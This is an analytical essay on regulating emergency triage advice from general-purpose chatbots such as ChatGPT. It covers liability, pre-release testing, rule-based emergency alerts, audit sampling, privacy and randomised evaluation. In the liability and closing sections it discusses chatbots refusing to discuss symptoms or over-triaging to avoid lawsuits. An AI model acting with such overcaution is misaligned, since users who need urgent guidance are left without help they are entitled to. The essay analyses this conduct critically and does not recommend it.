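Winning a lawsuit is of little use if the defendant can't pay. Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The company, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December it announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

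Babylon's collapse in 2023 showed that a widely used triage company can fail for financial reasons. In the United States, bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims usually have to wait until secured creditors are paid. A buyer can often acquire the bankrupt company's assets free of old claims, so a service may continue while the people it injured seek money from what is left of the seller. Liability insurance can help because the insurer may still pay, up to the policy's limit.

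Liability also gives a company less incentive to be careful when the damages could bankrupt it. A company with $32 million in assets that might cause $200 million of injuries can lose only the $32 million, so it has little financial reason to prevent the rest. An insurer with more money at stake might charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurers need claims data to set premiums, and there is very little for AI health advice. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. A small company that builds a triage app may therefore have neither the assets nor the insurance to pay for one serious injury.

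### Care, caution and refusal

The case for liability is that developers design the chatbots and should pay for the mistakes that result. If better questions about chest pain would cost a developer $5 million and prevent $20 million of injuries, a developer that pays for the injuries has good reason to add the questions. Lawsuits can also affect companies long before a judgment. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* advises health care and AI companies to treat the Winters suit as an early warning and reassess their disclosures and escalation procedures.

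*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on American malpractice law and found that a greater threat of liability was generally not associated with better care. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue. Patients who could sue received about 5% more intensive inpatient care, with no measurable benefit to their health.

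Developers may respond better to liability than doctors do. A doctor's insurance premium often depends little on individual performance. Doctors can also improve care only for their own patients, while a large AI company can improve the advice to everyone who uses a model by changing that model.

The change may not be an improvement, though. Someone injured because a heart attack was missed has more reason to sue than someone who wasted a night and got a bill for an unnecessary hospital trip. The EU directive also compensates injuries but not needless journeys. A developer that considers only its legal costs would therefore accept far more over-triage than patients or hospitals would want. It could also refuse to discuss symptoms at all, because the law rarely makes anyone liable for declining to give advice, even if the person who asked then stays at home with a heart attack.

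Winters has asked the court to order that ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. The order might save lives if ChatGPT first told the user to call an ambulance. But an emergency call handler would stay on the line, because someone alone with chest pain may need to know whether to unlock the front door or what to tell the ambulance service, and someone whose husband has collapsed may need instructions for resuscitation.

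English judges disagreed about the risk of such defensive behaviour in *Darnley*. The Court of Appeal feared that hospitals would tell receptionists only to ask patients for their details and to say nothing else. The Supreme Court thought this danger considerably overstated, because the law required only reasonable care and claimants still had to prove negligence and causation. The same limits would protect a chatbot developer. A court could also consider whether the developer had struck a reasonable balance between under-triage and over-triage, but it would have few agreed standards for judging that balance.

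## Which mechanisms could be applied to general-purpose models

A lawsuit starts only after an injury, and the court has few standards for judging the advice. Telephone triage services also had safeguards that worked before an injury or revealed patterns no single patient could see. Regulators could in principle apply seven of these safeguards to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but each relied on some feature of telephone triage, and these models lack many of those features.

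| Mechanism | What made it work in triage | Does that hold for a general-purpose model? | What could replace it, and who would run it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | One job and a short list of dispositions | Partly | Secret, scripted conversations about emergencies, run by a public institute | Good results may not carry over to real users |
| Licence or competency check | A board could stop one person from working | No | A permit for the developer, with graded penalties, from the device regulator | Suspending it would cut off millions of people at once |
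| Outside clinical body that approves the rules | Written questions led to fixed dispositions | No, but a developer could add fixed rules for emergencies | A published set of emergency rules, owned by medical colleges | Rules catch only what their authors foresaw |
| Control of updates | One owner and scheduled releases | One owner, but frequent changes | The same emergency tests before every change, run by the developer and spot-checked by the institute | It delays corrections as well as mistakes |
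| Routine audit of contacts | Recordings, and auditors entitled to hear them | Records exist, but outsiders have no right to read them | Automated screening, then review by independent clinicians with users' consent | The screening may miss the same emergencies as the model |
| Incident reporting and investigation | Somebody knew about both the advice and the harm | Rarely | Reports from emergency departments to a national investigator who can demand logs | Reports cannot show how common a failure is |
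| Evaluation of effects on the health system | Areas without the service, and hospital data | Not for the original launch, but possible for later changes | Randomised changes to the advice, studied by universities and health services | The model may be retired before the results arrive |

### Testing before release

An outside tester could measure both under-triage and over-triage without examining everything a model can do, by running a few hundred scripted conversations about emergencies and as many about harmless conditions that resemble them. Some should mention the symptom late, since a user may ask about chest pain halfway through a conversation about marathon training.

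OpenAI has proposed something similar for part of the market. Its *Keeping Patients First* (2026) asks American regulators to judge AI systems on representative clinical scenarios and monitoring after release, without "exhaustive condition-by-condition submissions". That is reasonable for a model that covers thousands of conditions, but the result depends on who picks the scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of the Mount Sinai team's original emergencies but none of the textbook ones that the team added later. The proposal for higher-risk systems also concerns those "intended for diagnosis or treatment", and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for either. David Blumenthal, a former US national coordinator for health IT, said of the company's proposals, "They're trying to have their cake and eat it too" (Advisory Board, 2026).

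Independent testing currently depends on researchers choosing to do it. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Isaac Kohane of Harvard called for such evaluation to be "routine, not optional". The Mount Sinai team plans to test later versions and to add children's cases, medication safety and languages other than English, but it can test only what OpenAI has already released. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accessed their models through companies' developer interfaces, so they did not test ChatGPT Health as its users see it. A public institute would need access to the finished product before release and would have to keep its test cases secret so that nobody could train a model on them.

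A product may perform better in a test than in real use, even if the test is well run. TORTUS AI, whose software drafts clinical notes from consultations, tested a safeguard against invented content and described the results in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The safeguard cut material outside the product's purpose from 2.2% of passages to 0.3% in simulated consultations, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones. A regulator could therefore use a test to block a version that misses obvious emergencies, but a pass would not show that users were safe.

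### Licensing a developer

Models can already pass licensing examinations. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 96% on questions drawn from the US medical licensing examination. It also cites a review that found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models used in clinics. Nurses who pass their licensing examination have also trained on real patients under supervision.

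A licence lets a nursing board stop one nurse from working, but a regulator that barred ChatGPT from answering health questions would affect more than 300 million people a week. A permit for a developer would need smaller penalties, such as a fine or an order to return to an earlier version, and would resemble the NHS Pathways licence more than a nurse's.

The nearest existing scheme is a voluntary one run by URAC, which accredits call centres and now also accredits developers and users of health care AI. Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* reports that URAC sends anonymised applications to an independent review board so that a company's size and reputation don't influence the decision. The first three accreditations went to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, according to HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations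 to Establish Industry Benchmarks*. None of them makes a leading general-purpose model. A hospital may insist on accreditation before it buys a product, but people who use a free chatbot at home are unlikely to ask for it, so a regulator would have to require it.

The permit should name the developer because nobody else can control the risk. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, argues in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. In a hospital, this means dividing responsibility among the maker, the hospital and the doctor, but a consumer chatbot involves only the developer and the user.

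### Fixed rules around a flexible model

An outside group of clinicians can approve NHS Pathways because its questions are written down. A language model has no written list of questions, but a developer could add one for emergencies, as a non-profit in India has done.

Noora Health's nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly about mothers and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems for alerting the nurses to emergencies. In the first, a language model read each message and used a list of danger signs to decide whether it was an emergency. In the second, a language model only translates the message and picks out details such as the stage of pregnancy and any symptoms from a list of 184 defined by clinicians. A set of 231 rules written by clinicians then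 determines whether the case is an emergency. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

The researchers tested both systems on 427 real messages, including 147 emergencies. The new system found 81% of the emergencies, up from 57%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell slightly, from 65% to 62%. Giving the model the full rules and letting it decide worked about as well. It found 84% of the emergencies, and 59% of its alarms were correct. The improvement therefore came from writing down what the clinicians knew. Having fixed rules make the decision also let the team trace each mistake to its cause.

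One pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167, and the system did not raise an alarm. The model had correctly identified severe hypertension, but the alarm rule covered only women enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies, and she was enrolled under general health. Clinicians can correct such a rule without changing the model, and they have added 48 rules since the system was introduced in June 2026.

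The new system still missed about one emergency in five. It advises nurses, not patients, and no randomised trial has yet tested its effect on health. Jagga and colleagues see an advantage in letting clinicians add a rule without repeating an expensive evaluation, but this is too relaxed, because a new rule can also cause many false alarms. Before the group responsible for NHS Pathways makes a change, it estimates the effect on ambulances and emergency departments.

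A chatbot developer could use the same design as a minimum standard. If a user's message matched the rules for a possible heart attack, the reply would have to begin by telling the user to call an ambulance, and the model could write the rest. Noora's system costs about $930,000 per billion messages, excluding translation. Medical colleges or specialist societies could own and publish the rules, so that any doctor could point out a gap.

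The list would have many gaps. Noora needed 231 rules for a service that mostly covers mothers and babies, and coroners still find omissions in NHS Pathways after many years. A model used worldwide would also need different versions of the list, since "go to hospital within the hour" is little use where the nearest hospital is a day away. But a list covering only the most common emergencies could still prevent many deaths, provided that the model still checked for the others.

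### Keeping updates from making triage worse

A chatbot developer controls its product centrally, as NHS England does with Pathways, but it can correct an error for every user in a day, or introduce one just as quickly, perhaps through a change unrelated to health. TORTUS AI wrote in its report to the MHRA that there is no established way to detect when a product like its own drifts from its intended purpose, so detection depends largely on doctors checking the output. Chatbot users are seldom able to check the health advice they receive in this way.

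Newer versions of a model are not necessarily safer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of conversations containing a high-risk answer rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Part of the rise may come from scoring each conversation by its worst reply, which gave longer conversations more chances to fail. People may also have asked newer models harder questions. Whatever the cause, these results came out months or years after the updates.

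Developers could run a standard set of cases before every change to the model, its instructions or its memory, and publish the results with a version number. Running about 450 different emergencies on both versions would detect a rise in under-triage from 5% to 10% about four times in five, at the usual statistical threshold. The set would also need harmless cases. Developers should also keep retired versions available to investigators, who otherwise cannot find out whether a dangerous answer was a fluke.

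Such checks would also delay corrections. After William Mead's death, almost 17 months passed before NHS 111 call handlers received new questions. A developer that finds its model telling people with strokes to lie down should be able to correct it the same day and complete the tests later.

### The arithmetic of an audit

Auditors at one English ambulance service listen to three calls a month from each call handler. In principle, a chatbot is easier to audit because it leaves a written record and a sample of 3,000 conversations can all come from one version of one model, whereas 3,000 calls might come from 1,000 handlers.

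The difficulty is that dangerous failures are rare. Suppose that 1 health conversation in 1,000 is an emergency and that the model under-triages 5% of those. The model then fails in 1 conversation in 20,000. Even at that rate, if each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users had one health conversation a week, it would under-triage 15,000 emergencies a week.

An auditor who reads 3,000 random conversations has only about a 14% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99995³⁰⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 60,000, because only about 60 of those would be emergencies. If the auditor could select only known emergencies, reading 60 conversations would give the same chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

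Finding those emergencies requires an automated screen, and companies already run similar ones for other purposes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of whether AI use weakens people's control over their own lives, used classifiers to sort about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. The classifiers selected 110,233 for further analysis, and no human read the raw text. If 5% of 1.5 million conversations concerned health, as on ChatGPT, about 75 would be emergencies at the assumed rate, enough for a weekly audit.

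A screen may miss the same emergencies that the model missed. For example, a man having a heart attack could mislead both the model and the screen if he writes that supper "isn't sitting right" and mentions his aching jaw only in passing. Suppose a developer screens a million health conversations, including 1,000 emergencies, of which the model under-triaged 50. Suppose also that the screen finds 98% of the emergencies that the model handled well but only 40% of the 50 it under-triaged.

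| | Emergencies | Found by the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Handled well | 950 | 931 |
| Under-triaged | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 951 |

This screen finds 95% of all emergencies, but only 20 of the 951 it finds are failures, so the audit would report an under-triage rate of 2.1% instead of 5%. A sample of 60 would have a 72% chance of including a failure, not 95%. If the screen also wrongly flagged 2% of the other conversations, clinicians would have to read about 1,300 flagged conversations to find 60 emergencies.

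Random checks of the unflagged conversations would hardly help, because only about one in 33,000 of them would be a failure. A second screen with different weaknesses, perhaps a model from another company, would help more, as would a screen that included the user's later messages. For example, if a user asked about heartburn on Monday and about living with a stent on Thursday, the second question would suggest that the heartburn was a symptom of a heart problem.

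The audit by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella has the same limitation. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to judge ChatGPT's answers, and it rated about one conversation in five high-risk. One researcher then read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, such as a missing referral to a professional (44%). Nobody checked the answers that Gemini had passed for dangerous ones. At the rates assumed above, their 15,555 conversations would have only slightly better than an even chance of including one under-triaged emergency. The high-risk rating covers a much wider range of faults, including unsafe doses and encouragement to rely on the chatbot.

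### Who may read the conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini judge ChatGPT's answers again for users who had disclosed health information in earlier conversations, this time taking that information into account. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had passed now failed, often because advice on exercise or diet did not suit the user's illness. An auditor who sees more of a user's history therefore finds more high-risk advice, but also reads more of the user's private information.

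People who ring a health line expect it to keep a clinical record, but chatbot users may mention an illness while asking for help with a divorce. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) sorted 179,057 ChatGPT conversations by their main health privacy risk, with categories for medical record numbers and for stigmatised conditions such as HIV and substance use. Deleting names does not fully protect privacy. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used language models to predict people's demographic traits from ChatGPT conversations.

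Keeping humans out of the review, as in the Claude study, gives users the most privacy, but it means that one AI system assesses another's output and no clinician can confirm the result. If users donate their conversations, humans can read them with permission. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people to export their whole ChatGPT histories, and a program on each person's own computer removed names and email addresses before upload. Researchers can do this without the company's cooperation. However, these donors were online workers and mostly young, and the method misses anyone who has died because of bad advice.

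Under a third arrangement, users would be asked when they connect their medical records to let independent clinicians, bound by medical confidentiality, read their flagged conversations in a secure system. The developer would learn about the errors the clinicians found but not which users they had chosen. Volunteers may differ from other users, but a large developer would need only a small share of its users to agree.

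Any audit could also make some people less safe. Someone who has taken too many pills and fears that a stranger will read the conversation may not ask for help. This is a good reason to make human review optional and to keep the findings away from police, insurers and employers.

### What happened next

An auditor who reads a conversation can judge the advice but usually cannot tell what happened to the user. Researchers in England could link calls to hospital records because a single health service held both. Developers generally have no link between conversations and hospital records. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a tool for people with Parkinson's disease, notes that systematic reviews have consistently identified the lack of assessment after release as a critical gap.

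OpenAI could begin to close that gap with the medical records that Americans can now connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* argues for stronger rights for patients to move their records between services, so that AI can help them understand their care. With separate consent, OpenAI could also use the connected records to check whether someone ChatGPT told to stay at home was in hospital the next day. At the rates assumed earlier, 100,000 consenting users who each had one health conversation a week would have about 100 emergencies a week, five of them under-triaged. Messaging users the next morning to ask how they felt would cost less, but a missing reply would not distinguish a user who was fine from one who had died.

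Triage services could also refer the caller to a doctor on duty or book an appointment. On a Saturday, a chatbot may tell a user to see a doctor within 24 hours even though every nearby surgery is closed until Monday.

Developers could arrange to transfer users to local nurse lines, along with a summary of the conversation if the user agreed. Nurses could then see what the chatbot had advised and report its mistakes. But somebody would have to pay for the nurses. NHS 111 takes about 54,500 calls a day, so another 5,000 a day from chatbots would increase its call volume by about 9%.

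HTN reports that Britain's National Commission wants manufacturers and healthcare providers to share responsibility for AI, with contracts that set out each side's risk controls. Someone using a chatbot at home has no healthcare provider to sign such a contract, so this arrangement would not cover them.

### Reporting harm

Sweden's nurse line often learns of its wrong assessments from other healthcare providers. This kind of feedback may be harder to get for chatbots, because a doctor treating a patient who sought care late for a heart attack may never learn that a chatbot had attributed the symptoms to indigestion.

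Public databases of AI incidents cannot fill the gap if they depend on news reports. One such database includes OECD's *Trump Administration Pushes AI Integration in U.S. Healthcare Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry about government policy on medical chatbots. According to its AI-generated summary, no actual harm has occurred. Such a database can alert readers to a new type of hazard, but most missed emergencies will never become news stories.

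*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* offers a standard form for reporting clinical incidents and near misses that involve language models. The form will be useful only if people have a reason to fill it in. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* cites research from other safety-critical fields showing that reporting incentives and confidential or non-punitive channels can strongly affect how many incidents are recorded. A developer with few reports may have a safe product, or its complaints page may be hard to find. A developer that faces lawsuits also has a reason not to look for more reports.

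Emergency departments would be a better source of cases. Staff could ask patients with heart attacks, strokes and sepsis whether they had consulted a person or an app before coming in. If a chatbot under-triaged 5% of such cases, a sample of 60 patients who had consulted it would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error, and selecting them would not depend on an automated screen. This method would miss people who died at home, but a coroner might find the chatbot conversation on their phone. In England, a coroner who saw a continuing risk could send a report to the developer, though it might be hard to make an American company reply.

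Someone must then investigate, with the power to demand the conversation, the model version and records of similar cases. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs provides an example of outside investigation in a public service. In October 2025 it began reviewing the department's use of generative AI, including two general-purpose chat tools that staff may use for work involving patient information (VA OIG, 2026). It warned of a patient safety risk in January, three weeks before it finished its analysis. It had the authority to review the tools because the department provided them. A national investigator would need new powers to do the same for a chatbot that people use at home.

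### Measuring the effect on everyone

Turner and colleagues compared the NHS 111 pilots with three areas that did not have the service. It is too late to do this for chatbots because people everywhere already use them. But a developer could still randomise a change, for example by giving half its users in one region a new reply to questions about chest pain. Researchers could then compare emergency visits and late heart attacks among users who agreed to share their records.

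An Indian project has shown that randomising chatbot users is practical. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant that randomly assigned users to one of two versions. Over 14 days, users of the version that looked up reference material before answering sent 62% more messages about maternal health than users of the other version. The team also checked for safety failures every week. It acknowledged that more messages do not show that users knew more or were healthier.

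Without randomisation, it is hard to tell what a chatbot has changed. OpenAI cites a study of over 155,000 adults eligible for a drug that prevents HIV. Those who used a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology were three times as likely to start the drug as those who didn't, but they may already have been more interested in taking it.

Universities and health services should run such studies, because a developer has little reason to count extra visits to hospitals it doesn't run. A model may be replaced before a trial of it ends. The Wiltshire trial took a year, while OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT Health in about six months. Researchers could get more lasting results by testing a feature that will carry over to later models, such as whether the advice to call an ambulance comes first.

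### Compared with a web search or nothing

The best argument against strict rules is that many users have no nurse to ask. At ten at night, the man with the tight chest may have to choose between a chatbot, a search engine and his own judgement. A rule that makes the chatbot refuse to answer, or leads its provider to withdraw it from his country, protects him only if what he does instead is safer.

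Suppose that 1,000 people with emergencies consult a chatbot that under-triages 5% of them, or 50 people, and that 20% would under-triage themselves without it. If a new rule deters 300 of them from using the chatbot, about 60 of those will under-triage themselves, so the rule does net harm even if it eliminates the chatbot's errors for the other 700. If the rule deters only 100, about 20 of those will under-triage themselves, so it helps only if it also cuts the chatbot's error rate below about 3.3%.

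The argument depends on the chatbot being better than the alternative, and there is little evidence that it is. In the Oxford study, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. Newer models may now be better than the alternative. If they are not, strict rules would do little harm to users' triage decisions, although users would still lose a convenient source of explanations.

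Developers' own figures don't show how many people lack an alternative. OpenAI reports that seven in ten American health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But about 63% would fall outside those nine hours even if people asked evenly through the day and night. OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. By its figures, though, such places accounted for only about 4% of health messages in Wyoming, the state with the highest share. Cost and closing times probably keep more American users from care than distance does.

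In England, a patient can ring NHS 111 for free and usually get through within a minute or two. A chatbot that keeps the patient from ringing helps only if it does better than NHS 111. In a country without such a line, the same chatbot might help even if it made more mistakes than NHS 111 does.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a missing referral does the most damage where clinicians are hard to reach, and the same is true of bad advice in general. In one of their conversations, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. A family with a regular doctor would have a good chance of being told otherwise at the next visit.

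Poor access is a strong argument against refusals and against permits that a regulator can suspend overnight. It is a much weaker argument against hidden tests, version records or questions in emergency departments, since none of these takes the chatbot away from anyone. But they cost money, and a testing programme that cost $2 million a year would hardly affect OpenAI but could close a non-profit that answers questions from new mothers. Regulators could avoid this by tying the requirements to the number of users, and by paying for tests of small services that reach people with no other source of advice.
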